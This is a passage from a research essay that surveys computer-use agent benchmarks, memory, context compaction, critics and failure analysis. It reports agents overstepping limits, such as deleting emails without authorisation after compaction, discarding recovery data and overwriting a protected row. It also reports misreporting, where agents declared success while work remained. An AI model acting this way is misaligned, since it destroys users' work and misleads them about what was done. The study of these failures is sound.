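A good planner can sometimes work around the delay. The agent can tell that a button is moving by comparing two screenshots, and can then wait for it to stop or use the keyboard. If it keeps clicking where the button used to be, it has the same problem as the agent in Visual Studio Code.

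## Keeping track of the task and noticing mistakes

The agent that kept missing the "Open" button only had to remember its last few attempts, but longer tasks require an agent to remember much more. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes a run in which an agent had to file a travel expense claim. At step 9 it read a policy document that gave an account code for each type of expense, and it needed those codes at step 290. In between, it read receipts in the user's email, checked them against bank charges and found an employee number in an old claim. It submitted the new claim at step 492, with an error in the location for a daily allowance and a few images missing from the attachments.

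### Where the record is kept

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to send it a record of the task every time. The record must fit in the model's context window, the most text and images it can take in at once, and screenshots fill this window quickly. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the harness keeps the full list of past actions but only the latest few screenshots. If the agent opened a policy document to look up some codes, the list still shows that it opened the document after the screenshot is dropped, but the codes are lost unless the agent wrote them down.

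Some agents write notes as they work. A prompt in *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026) instructs the agent to use its memory only when it has to store or compare something across steps. Notes are short and easy to reread, but the agent has to predict what it will need later. For example, it won't note account codes at step 9 if it doesn't predict that they will matter. A note can also be false, as when an agent records a file as saved before saving it.

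Stored screenshots preserve details that the agent didn't think to note, but the agent then has to find the right one among hundreds and work out what was happening at the time. *MemU-Bench* (2026) points out that meaning is explicit in text conversations, whereas a screen history is a series of pictures and clicks, with evidence of the work's purpose spread across applications. The benchmark gives agents vague requests that make sense only in light of the user's past activity. Plain summaries of that activity helped general models far more than they helped models specialised for operating screens.

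Each method loses some information, and the loss grows with the length of the task. *MementoGUI* (2026) lists forgotten observations, repeated actions and lost subgoals among the problems that appear as success rates fall on longer tasks.

### What a summary leaves out

When the record outgrows the context window, the harness shortens it, a process called context compaction. Usually the harness asks the model to summarise its work so far, then continues from the summary alone. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, anything compaction discards does not reach the model again in that session.

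In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to side constraints, instructions about how to do a task rather than what to achieve. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

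The constraint was missing from the summary in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the constraint remained (8%). Losing the constraint made a violation much more likely, although most sessions without it had no violation.

In a larger set of tests, which used several compaction methods and mostly small or open models, only 17% of side constraints survived on average. The results varied widely, with GPT-5.4-mini keeping 98% of the constraints in one setting and under 7% in another. In one set of conversations, about 90% of constraints survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but far fewer did at 100,000.

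In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in stronger models working on long programming and research tasks. In one benchmark, the agent has to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of these rules, and the tenth left out about two.

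Yet the models with the largest context windows scored almost the same however often the harness compacted their history. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its own files to check its progress, but the rules exist only in the conversation. In real sessions with users, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as they dropped specifications of what to build. In the household budget example, a summary would probably keep "change the rent to 450" but might well lose "leave the other cells alone", and a benchmark that checks only the rent would not detect the loss.

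These agents worked through text and tools instead of a screen. Screen agents have the same kind of limit, and screenshots make them reach it sooner.

### What OSWorld 2.0 tests

The XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. It has 108 workflows, such as filing expenses, applying for a visa, editing a video and rebuilding a machine part from a drawing. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for a task in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, averaged 318 actions per task when it could issue only one at a time.

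The agent works with ordinary desktop programs and 31 websites that the researchers host, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. Each task begins in a workspace that already contains files, messages and accounts. In 43 tasks, the agent has to find information that the instruction doesn't mention and that isn't in an obvious place, such as the employee number in the old expense claim.

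In ten tasks, something changes while the agent is working, for example when a new email alters the requirements. In six, the agent should ask the user for help. A language model plays the user and answers only from facts prepared for the task. In one of these tasks, a student applying for a visa has a bank certificate for $12,000 but needs to show $18,000. One agent filled in the whole application, noticed the shortfall and asked for a new certificate before submitting. When the new file arrived, the agent noticed that it had the same account number and deposit date as the old one, and asked about that too. Weaker agents submitted the application without the missing evidence.

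To find out which difficulties caused failures, the researchers also labelled the difficulties in individual runs. They labelled a difficulty "handled" if the agent reached it and dealt with it, "blocked" if the agent reached it and failed because of it, and "untested" if the agent never reached it, failed for another reason or took a shortcut around it. For example, one task asks the agent to play a fast browser game, which is meant to test whether it can react in time. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, wrote a script that read the picture and pressed the keys. The run got a passing score, but the difficulty was labelled "untested" because the script was a shortcut around it.

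*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes from these labels and a reading of the runs that agents are good at individual actions but fail to maintain an overall picture of the task in long runs. They lose track of constraints, miss new information, guess when they should ask, and don't check their work. The paper says they do worst when they must recover or maintain information that isn't in front of them.

The benchmark's scores support this last claim less than the paper suggests. Opus 4.7 earned about 50% of the available credit on tasks with unstated information, and only 44% on tasks that required precise visual work. The researchers also found that agents still misread or misused what was visible on the screen in 46% of Opus 4.7's runs and 20% of GPT-5.5's. Particular runs provide better evidence for the diagnosis, because they show what the agent knew and when.

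### Rules that change halfway through

In one task, the agent helps an accountant who has a spreadsheet of purchase requests from several teams. The manager has posted the rules in a team chat, including budget limits, approved sellers and some exceptions. The agent has to decide which requests comply and enter those in an order form.

While the agent is reading the requests, new messages arrive. One reverses an earlier decision about a camera for the marketing team. A later one corrects two errors in the rules: the limit for hardware is $2,000, not $1,000, and the approved hardware seller is now CenTech Solutions.

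Suppose the agent has already rejected a $1,500 laptop from CenTech and approved a $900 monitor from the previous seller. Both decisions were right when the agent made them but are now wrong. Even if the agent carries out its original plan perfectly, the form will be wrong, so it has to notice the message, work out which of its decisions depended on the old rules, and change them.

The models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed a late message approving a request for Salesforce, a type of business software. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases after it. MiniMax M3, a weaker open model, changed the protected row, missed the late approval, and entered rejected requests.

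Opus 4.7 made its error because its understanding of the task was outdated. GPT-5.5 overwrote a row because it carried out a subgoal incorrectly, which better memory of the chat would not have prevented. Each model completed three of the ten tasks that changed partway through, though this doesn't prove that it noticed the changes, since it may have found a shortcut.

### A pop-up that keeps moving

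In another task, the user wants to reserve a hotel suite in Paris. An advertisement pops up over the search results and drifts around the screen. The agent finds the close button in its screenshot and clicks there, but by then the pop-up has moved.

*OSWORLD 2.0* describes a run in which an agent's clicks failed to close a pop-up because of the delay between screenshot and click. The agent also failed to track the pop-up's state. The same pop-up had stayed open the whole time, but the agent noted that "the popup keeps reappearing", as if each click had closed one pop-up and another had opened. An agent that makes this mistake has little reason to change how it clicks, because it thinks its clicks are working.

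Agents can sometimes work around the delay, although the paper argues that more reasoning cannot make up for it and calls some tasks of this kind structurally impossible for agents that work from separate screenshots. The researchers' own labels show that Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout page. GPT-5.5 also completed the task, by bypassing the page's visible controls.

### How agents spend their effort

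The researchers also divided runs into five-step stretches and classified what the agent was doing in each. Recovering from and repairing errors took up less than 7% of each model's effort. Checking results took about another 10%. The largest shares went to locating things on the screen (15.5%), working out how tools behave (13.8%) and extracting information (12.8%).

*OSWORLD 2.0* infers that more self-repair would bring large gains, but whether it would depends on why agents do so little of it. An agent won't try to repair an error it hasn't noticed, however much time it has. In 75% to 83% of runs, depending on the model, the agent stopped or declared success while important work remained or without checking the result properly. This suggests that agents often failed to notice their errors.

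Agents were also bad at recovering from mistakes. In 57% to 95% of runs, they repeatedly tried to recover without learning anything useful. These loops seem to have been common but short, since repetition rarely took more than 2% of a model's effort, far less than in the long failed runs that Abhyankar and colleagues examined.

Models also differed in whether they worked through the screen or through code, which includes editing files and sending commands directly to applications. The table gives the main method in each model's 108 runs.

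| Model | Mostly code | Mostly screen | Both | No settled method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77 | 5 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 29 | 51 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 15 | 67 | 8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 14 | 12 | 36 | 46 |

One GPT-5.5 run did not fit any of these categories. The harness made GPT-5.5 write even its clicks in Python, which may have encouraged it to use code, but MiniMax M3 had the same requirement and seldom relied mainly on code. GPT-5.5's approach was efficient, but it went wrong when a constraint was visible only in the application or when the user needed a file with a particular internal structure. Opus 4.7 tended to respect the application's structure but lose details over a long run.

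GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their 216 runs. This includes changing system settings, forcing programs to close, and using commands that a website doesn't offer its users. In about 14% of runs, the agent read application data that the interface hides. In one case, GPT-5.5 repeatedly shut down an office program, then discarded the recovery data without asking the user.

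We would expect a planner to find another route when a button doesn't respond. But users normally assume limits on how an agent may reach their goal, and an agent that discards recoverable work has ignored one of them. These workarounds therefore give us little reason to think that agents cannot plan, but they are good evidence that agents' plans leave out things the user cares about.

### Memories of earlier tasks

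*MemGUI-Bench* (2026) distinguishes short-term memory, which an agent uses within a task, from long-term memory, which carries experience from one task to the next. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) studied long-term memory in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, examples from earlier successful runs on similar tasks and examined how its failures changed on 316 OSWorld tasks.

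A language model read each run and labelled four kinds of failure. The agent could misjudge the goal, its progress or the next step; misread the screen; overlook an operation hidden in a menu or behind a shortcut; or choose the right target but misclick. A run could have several labels. The table shows how often each label applied, in percent, with the success rate in the first column.

| Memory | Success | Misjudged goal or progress | Misread screen | Missed hidden operation | Misclicked |
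|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 67.1 | 27.5 |
| Full screenshots | 20.4 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 78.8 | 36.1 |
| Cropped screenshots | 25.8 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 60.3 | 32.1 |
| Cropped, with narrower search and recovery examples | 27.2 | 67.1 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 22.5 |

Full screenshots helped the agent understand its task and, slightly, the state of the screen, but they made it more likely to overlook hidden operations and to misclick. Choi and colleagues think irrelevant detail in the screenshots distracted it. In one task, the agent has to add a "dissolve" effect to a slide using a setting behind a small icon in a sidebar. A full screenshot from an earlier run shows the icon among dozens of others, while a picture cropped to the icon makes it obvious where to click.

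The full system reduced all four kinds of failure. It searches only for examples relevant to the current subgoal, and when a detector flags an error, it supplies examples of agents recovering from similar errors. In a video-streaming task, the agent without memory misclicked the Play button and assumed it had finished, while the agent given recovery examples used a keyboard shortcut to reopen the right window and completed the task.

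Misread screens became much less common only with this last version. It added both the narrower search and the recovery examples, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible. The system didn't help on 50 tasks from WebForge, a benchmark of web tasks, where the agent succeeded 2% of the time with or without memory. Examples from other tasks also don't record what an agent has already done in the current one, so the study provides little evidence about forgotten constraints.

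### Checking each step

Some systems use a second model, called a critic, to check each action before the harness carries it out. This matters most for actions that the agent can't undo, such as sending an email. But a critic that reads only the agent's description of an action will approve "click Save" even if the coordinates point somewhere else.

Lee and colleagues trained a critic that checks the coordinates of each click the agent proposes. The harness draws a red cross on the screenshot at that point. The critic identifies what is under the cross, predicts what the click will do and judges whether this would help with the task. If it rejects the click, it explains why, and the agent tries again.

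The critic also keeps a short list of what the agent has achieved. After every action, it compares the screenshots from before and after, works out what changed and updates the list. In a typical entry, the critic notes that the agent opened the downloads folder and confirmed that a subfolder was empty. The agent reads the list before choosing its next action.

With both functions, the average success rate of Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, rose from 41.4% to 50.4% across web, phone and Windows benchmarks. An open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, improved from 31.0% to 38.3%. Earlier kinds of critic had helped neither model much. Of the five tested, none raised Gemini's average and one lowered it by five points.

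Lee and colleagues then tested the action check and the running record separately on the web tasks. Gemini succeeded 30.0% of the time with neither, 35.1% with the action check, 42.9% with the running record and 45.5% with both. The four conditions ranked in the same order for Qwen. These tasks allowed only 15 steps, so agents evidently lose track of their progress well before they fill a context window.

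The running record also seems a fairer test of planning than the action check. With the record, the agent learns what has happened but still has to decide what to do next, whereas a critic that explains why an action is wrong may supply part of the plan. But the record does more than help the agent remember, because the critic compares screenshots and can report that a click had no effect, which the agent may never have noticed.

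With Qwen, the full system increased the time per step from 8.2 to 17.4 seconds. The record alone increased it to 11.5 seconds.

### Is losing a constraint a failure to plan?

Researchers don't agree on how to classify these failures. *OSWORLD 2.0* classifies lost constraints as "planning or goal drift". Choi and colleagues treat a false belief that an action succeeded as a planning failure and a misread screen as a perception failure, even though misreading the screen may cause the false belief.

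One argument for calling a lost constraint a planning failure comes from Carlsmith's definition, which requires plans to rest on models of the world. Once the hardware limit has risen to $2,000, an agent that still rejects everything above $1,000 has a defective plan, even if it fills in the form correctly. An agent also needs to know which subgoals are complete to choose the next one, so losing track of them seems to be a planning failure too, as it would be for a chess player who forgot where the pieces were.

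On the other hand, people with poor memories still plan. Someone who writes a good shopping list and leaves it at home has planned the shopping but failed to carry out the plan. Carlsmith's later essay also treats a system's ability to keep to its chosen plan as a matter of "execution coherence", separate from its ability to produce good plans.

I think each argument is right about some cases, and that the way the agent lost the constraint decides which one applies.

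If the agent in the purchase-order task reads the chat once and never returns to it, its plan was incomplete. An agent that knows the manager is still sending messages should plan to check them again before submitting the form. Leaving out this subgoal is the same sort of error as planning to edit a file but forgetting to include saving it.

Now suppose the agent reads the correction but a summary later removes it. The plan was sound until the harness shortened the record, so this looks more like the forgotten shopping list. But the model usually writes the summary and so selects what to leave out. Judging what a later step will need is part of planning, so the failure is partly the model's.

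In other cases, the agent still has the information but doesn't use it. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes agents that noticed a problem with their work and submitted it anyway. These agents failed to replan, which is a more serious fault than losing a line from a summary.

The answer also depends on whether we are assessing the model alone or the whole system, including its harness. The system plans worse if the harness deletes a user's rule and better if it keeps good notes, even though the model's abilities stay the same. We need to assess the whole system to predict what a deployed agent will do. But if we want to know whether a better harness could suddenly make the agent a capable planner, we need to know what the model can do with an accurate record.

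### What notes and reminders restore

The simplest test is to repeat the constraint. When Wang and colleagues did this in the email experiment, in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have persisted partly because a summary can also misdescribe the task. In one session, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into an instruction to delete promotional emails, so a reminder would have conflicted with what the agent took to be its job.

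Wang and colleagues had more success when they prevented the loss of the user's constraints. A separate program extracted the constraints into a list and attached it to every summary. Over 90% of the constraints survived, and models then chose the compliant option 93% to 96% of the time. The test was mostly multiple choice, which is easier than obeying a rule throughout a long task.

Storing information where the agent can look it up may not be enough. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it, but scores did not improve. On one benchmark, the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, the model most harmed by frequent compaction, fell further, from 0.38 to about 0.24. The agent has to realise that something is missing before it will search for it, which isn't necessary when every summary lists the constraints.

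*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate components to track the task and carry it out. A manager keeps a list of requirements, results and known facts, and chooses the next subgoal, but it can't see or operate the computer. An executor carries out that one subgoal, starting with a fresh context window. An auditor then inspects the computer without changing anything and reports what was done. The manager marks an item as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it, regardless of what the executor reports.

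In one run without this system, an agent noticed that a window in a network analysis program was not responding, but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. With the system, the manager recorded the failed attempt and which evidence was still missing, and later executors collected that evidence instead. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

On 34 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, Opus 4.7 completed 12 with the system and 7 without it. On all 108 tasks, a weaker model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, completed 9 with the system and 3 without it. The system could also send some subgoals to an executor that worked through the command line, so these gains don't come from the record alone. A closer comparison used WeaveBench, which has 114 tasks that mix screen and command-line work. Qwen 3.7-Plus ran in Claude Code both times and completed 92 tasks with the system and 59 without it.

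The same model filled all three roles, so the subgoals didn't come from a stronger planner. The model could evidently plan better than its unaided runs suggested. But the system also gave it independent checks, fresh starts and more computation, using 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from remembering.

Even with the audited record, Opus 4.7 left 22 of the 34 tasks unfinished. Ma and colleagues note that an auditor can detect a wrong result and prompt another attempt, but it can't supply an ability the model lacks, such as reading an image correctly or solving a mathematical problem.

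## What success rates and failure labels show

An agent's success rate combines the effects of accurate records, well-aimed clicks and sound plans in one number. Success rates have risen steeply since 2024. Researchers have also read through failed runs and labelled each with a cause, but they reached different conclusions about whether agents mainly plan badly or act badly.

### From 12% to 85% on OSWorld

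The best agent that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 completed about 12% of OSWorld's tasks, while people completed about 72%. An agent that Yang and colleagues later built around GPT-5 completed 61%. Future Humanism (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 75% in March 2026, the first general-purpose model to score above the human figure. By June, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached 85.4%, Claude Fable 5 85.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 83.4%, according to a comparison in R&D World (2026) that draws on the companies' own documents.

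The scores from 61% upwards come from OSWorld-Verified, a 2025 revision of the test in which XLANG Lab fixed more than 300 problems. Epoch AI found that XLANG Lab changed most of the task instructions in the revision and another 10% afterwards. Repairing a broken task can raise an agent's score even if the agent is no better. The human figure comes from the original version, so GPT-5.4's 75% doesn't show that it uses a computer better than people do.

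Even so, Epoch AI attributes much of the rise to real improvement, though which skills improved is less clear. About 15% of the tasks need only typed commands in a terminal, and in another 30% a script can replace much of the clicking. Agents that can run code score considerably higher than agents limited to the screen, so part of the rise may reflect agents getting better at programming.

Most OSWorld tasks are also short. The median task, such as filling the background of an open picture with green, takes six actions, and only 5% of tasks take more than 50. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can follow a plan for hundreds of steps.

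Some tasks mainly test whether the agent guesses what the user meant. One task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on three slides, without specifying whether to move the box or the text inside it. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers thought the meaning was fairly clear, and the other thought the task was hopelessly ambiguous. An agent that guesses wrong fails even if its plan is reasonable and its clicks are accurate.

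The useful range of scores is also narrower than 0 to 100%. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes them by saying so. An agent that gave up on every task would therefore score about 8%, not far below the best score of 2024. Epoch AI reviewed the tasks and found serious errors in about 10% of them. If every error caused a failure, a perfect agent would score about 90%. Some errors instead let incorrect work pass, so 90% isn't a strict limit, but scores around 85% leave little room to distinguish the best agents.

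### Partial and binary scores

OSWorld 2.0 has much longer tasks and two kinds of score. According to Epoch AI, each task has about 27 weighted checkpoints on average. The binary score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints it passes.

Suppose an agent is graded on 27 equally weighted checkpoints for filing a travel expense claim. It enters the correct employee number, account codes and amounts, but gives the wrong location for one daily allowance and leaves out two receipts. It passes 24 checkpoints, so its partial score is 24/27, or 89%, but its binary score is zero, the same as if it had never opened the form.

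Both scores are useful. The binary score reflects the fact that the employer may have to reject the claim. The partial score shows that the agent completed most of a long task, which matters more for judging whether it can plan.

The two scores also reveal how well agents do on the tasks they don't finish. If $P$ is the partial score, $B$ is the binary score and $q$ is the average credit on unfinished tasks, then

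$$P = B + (1-B)q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{P-B}{1-B}$$

The table applies this to results collected by Steel.dev, a company that tracks published scores and how each was obtained. All figures are percentages.

| Model or agent | Who ran it | Partial | Binary | Credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Benchmark's authors | 49.5 | 13.0 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's authors | 54.8 | 20.6 | 43 |
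| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI, a co-author | 62.7 | 27.3 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, a co-author | 68.3 | 31.4 | 54 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, its developer | 66.9 | 32.0 | 51 |
| Sai | Simular, its developer | 73.0 | 28.3 | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9 | 41.7 | 62 |

The Opus 4.8 result dates from June 2026. Later models finished more tasks and got further in the ones they didn't finish. But most of the 60% to 73% scores that companies announced that summer were partial scores, while binary scores were near 30%. Readers who compare a partial score of 70% with the 85% on the original OSWorld will greatly underestimate how much harder the longer tasks are.

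The choice of score can also change which agent looks better. Sai's partial score is higher than Muse Spark's, but Muse Spark finished more tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning was raised from medium to maximum, its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, but it finished nine tasks instead of ten.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, against 70.2% for Opus 5, on the tasks that work without internet access. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed partial scores on the offline tasks of a newer version, OSWorld 2.1: 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's score was about seven points higher than in September, so some of the apparent progress between the two versions probably comes from changes to the test or the way it was run. Anthropic's table has no binary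 scores, so it doesn't show how many of these long tasks the models finished completely.

### What the step limit changes

Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists scores at three step limits. With 150 steps, Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 20.3% and GPT-5.5 had 46.7%. With 500 steps, the scores were 49.1% and 49.5%. GPT-5.5 could send several actions in one step, whereas Opus 4.7 sent one at a time. The large gap at 150 steps therefore reflects how quickly each agent worked under its harness more than how well it planned.

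Companies also differ in how they choose the score they report. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic's 70.6% for Opus 5 is an average over five runs, while Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three. OpenAI reports the highest score at any level of reasoning effort. Differences of a few points between companies' scores therefore mean little.

### Wrong verdicts

Benchmarks can also score a correct run as a failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models judged every run from its screenshots, actions and reasoning. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs, including all those the models disagreed on.

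They found that 15.3% of the failing verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the agent had succeeded but the checker rejected its work, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One WebArena agent correctly listed five recommended books but was still marked as failing. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

For OSWorld, the checker had wrongly rejected 8 of the 57 runs it marked as failures (14%). If that rate applied to an agent that scores 70%, about 4 of the 30 percentage points counted as failures would really be successes. The share of failures that are wrongly marked may be higher for better agents, because they make fewer mistakes but face the same faulty checks. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their study doesn't show how often the checker passes runs that should fail.

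### The same task, attempted again

An agent may fail a task once and succeed on the next attempt. *NaturalGAIA* (Zheng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on tasks that chain several searches together, often across different phone apps. It reports how often an agent succeeded on one attempt and how often it succeeded at least once in four attempts.

An existing phone agent, Mobile-Agent-e, succeeded 22.9% of the time on one attempt and 68.6% within four when it used Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every task had the same 22.9% chance of success on each attempt, and attempts were independent, we would expect

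$$1-(1-0.229)^4 \approx 0.65$$

The agent was able to complete most of the tasks that it failed on its first attempt, so a single failure was weak evidence that it lacked the ability.

Zheng and colleagues' stronger agent showed a different pattern with Gemini 3.0 Pro. It succeeded 51.4% of the time on one attempt and 80.0% within four, whereas the same calculation predicts 94%. It failed all four attempts on one task in five. Those repeated failures are more likely to reflect a missing ability, although a broken app or missing information could also cause them. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 35 tasks, so the comparison is rough.

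People who rely on an agent usually need it to succeed every time. If only one of four attempts works, they may be unable to tell which one.

### Live websites

Benchmarks on live websites include the changes and interruptions that hosted copies leave out. When Xue and colleagues tested agents on Online-Mind2Web in 2025, OpenAI's Operator completed about 61% of the 300 tasks. SeeAct, a research prototype from early 2024, completed about 30%, and several newer agents did no better.

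By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra, with an updated harness, finished Mind2Web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the company's previous system. The speedup is useful, but it doesn't show how much more often the agent succeeds.

Live websites also make scores harder to compare over time. Dong and colleagues examined 23 failed runs from AssistantBench, a benchmark of questions about the open web, and found that five failed because the task no longer worked. In one of the five, one search engine returned an error and another required proof that the visitor was human. An agent that met the same obstacle a year earlier might have had an easier way around it.

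### Following progress through a run

Success rates don't show where a run went wrong, so *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures progress during the task. It divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which the agent can attempt only after completing earlier ones. People reviewed recorded runs and marked which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. This produced 67,264 labels.

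A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then judged new runs in the same way. It agreed with people 94.1% of the time on whether the agent had completed a subgoal, nearly as often as people agreed with each other. The table shows the percentage of steps of each kind that made progress, and the percentage of tasks in which the agent completed every possible subgoal.

| Model | Clicks | Dragging and moving | Keyboard | Tasks completed |
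|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3 | 41.0 | 89.2 | 76.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5 | 74.3 | 92.6 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0 | 73.9 | 92.9 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9 | 66.5 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 78.2 | 28.9 |

MiniMax M3 seems to be bad at carrying out actions. Its keyboard steps usually made progress but its clicks usually didn't, and Wang and colleagues saw it repeatedly miss the button that closes a window.

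Among the strongest models, better mouse use didn't bring many more successes. Opus 4.8 clicked more effectively than Opus 4.7 and was far better at dragging, but it completed only one percentage point more tasks. It took 67 steps per task instead of 99. More effective mouse actions seem to have saved time more than they prevented failures, although the models may differ in other ways that offset the benefit.

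These percentages reflect planning as well as aim, because a click that lands precisely on the wrong menu makes no progress and lowers the figure for clicks. The judge was also noticeably worse than people at deciding whether a step made progress, so the figures for each kind of action are less reliable than the completion rates.

The step labels also show weak planning in successful runs. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on unrelated actions. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each impossible subgoal, compared with 39.8 for Claude Sonnet 5. A success rate doesn't measure how soon an agent recognises that a plan cannot work.

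### Finding the first mistake

For *CUADebug*, human annotators worked backwards through 184 failed OSWorld runs, from the bad result to the earliest step that introduced a new mistake. They attributed 110 failures (60%) to reasoning and control, 36 (20%) to perception, 25 (14%) to grounding and interaction, and 13 (7%) to the computer or the benchmark.

In one run, the agent had to make the slide numbers in a presentation red. It clicked once on a number, which selected the surrounding frame instead of the text. The agent then applied the formatting and reported success, but the number stayed grey. The annotators put the failure label on the click, because everything after it depended on that selection. Someone reading only the end of the run would see an agent that failed to check its work.

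Grounding and interaction errors caused 9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures, 21% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 27% of Qwen 3.5's, although the last two figures come from only about 30 runs each.

"Reasoning and control" covers leaving out a subgoal, forgetting an earlier observation, misjudging whether the task is finished, and taking an action that contradicts the stated plan. The 60% therefore combines failures to plan, to track the task, and to act on a plan.

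A correct failure label can also hide later mistakes if it names only the first one. In one test, the agent started again just before its original mistake, with a person's explanation of what had gone wrong. It avoided that mistake in 72 runs but made a new critical error in 43 of them.

### Failing to notice the result

Dong and colleagues also looked for the earliest decisive failure, but gave verification and feedback its own category. Of the 122 runs in which the agent was really at fault, they attributed 39% to verification and feedback, 35% to planning, and 14% to execution and grounding. The rest were ambiguous or fitted none of these categories.

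The most common fault was repeating an action that had no effect, which happened in 30% of the runs. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Under the study's rules, such repetition is a verification failure if the agent has a workable plan but doesn't notice that its action changed nothing, and a planning failure if the agent can't think of another approach.

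The screen looks the same in both cases, so the labeller has to judge what the agent understood. Unsurprisingly, the two models labelling these runs agreed much less about causes than about whether the agent had failed. Their agreement on causes was 0.41, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### When execution appears to be the problem

Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that operational errors were the main failure for every agent they tested, at 19% to 30%. They define these errors as imprecise actions based on a correct reading of the screen. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, planning and reasoning errors came to only 2.9%, and missing knowledge of how an app works to 11.4%.

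These percentages can't be shares of all failures. For Zheng and colleagues' agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro, operational errors were the largest of five categories at 20.0%, and perceptual errors were 3.3%. Even if the other three categories were 20.0% each, the total would be only 83%. The denominator may include successful attempts, so the 2.9% is not comparable with the 60% in *CUADebug*.

The ranking still conflicts with the other studies. A difference between models cannot explain this, because Zheng and colleagues and *CUADebug* both tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. One found far more operational errors than planning errors, while the other found 76 failures of reasoning and control and 11 of grounding and interaction.

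The harness probably explains part of it. In Zheng and colleagues' system, a planner divides the request into small tasks and passes the result of each one to the next. The executor handles one task at a time, so it has fewer chances to lose track of the overall request.

Operational errors in this system include actions that were correct when the agent chose them. Zheng and colleagues attribute many of the errors to pop-ups and other changes that occur while the model is processing, and *CUADebug* would classify some of these as timing problems in the environment. The executor taps elements by their identifiers, so none of the errors are clicks that missed a button by a few pixels.

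The failure in the slide-number run could be labelled in three ways, depending on the labelling rule. The annotators called it a grounding error because the agent selected the wrong element. Annotators who focused on the agent's false report of success could call it a verification failure, and those who focused on why the agent used a single click could call it missing knowledge of the program. All three labels are accurate, and each corresponds to a different remedy that could have prevented the failure.

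The share of failures attributed to planning can also change when an agent's planning stays the same. Suppose the agent attempts 100 tasks and fails 40 because of misclicks and 20 because of bad plans, so planning accounts for a third of its failures. If more accurate clicking lets it complete those 40 tasks, planning accounts for all 20 remaining failures.

### What rising scores imply

The rise in scores is evidence that these agents do at least some planning. An agent that only recalled familiar procedures might do well on OSWorld's short, common tasks, but finishing a third of OSWorld 2.0's workflows requires combining information from a workspace the agent hasn't seen. An agent could still learn recurring patterns from practice on similar tasks, so the scores don't rule out a large role for recall.

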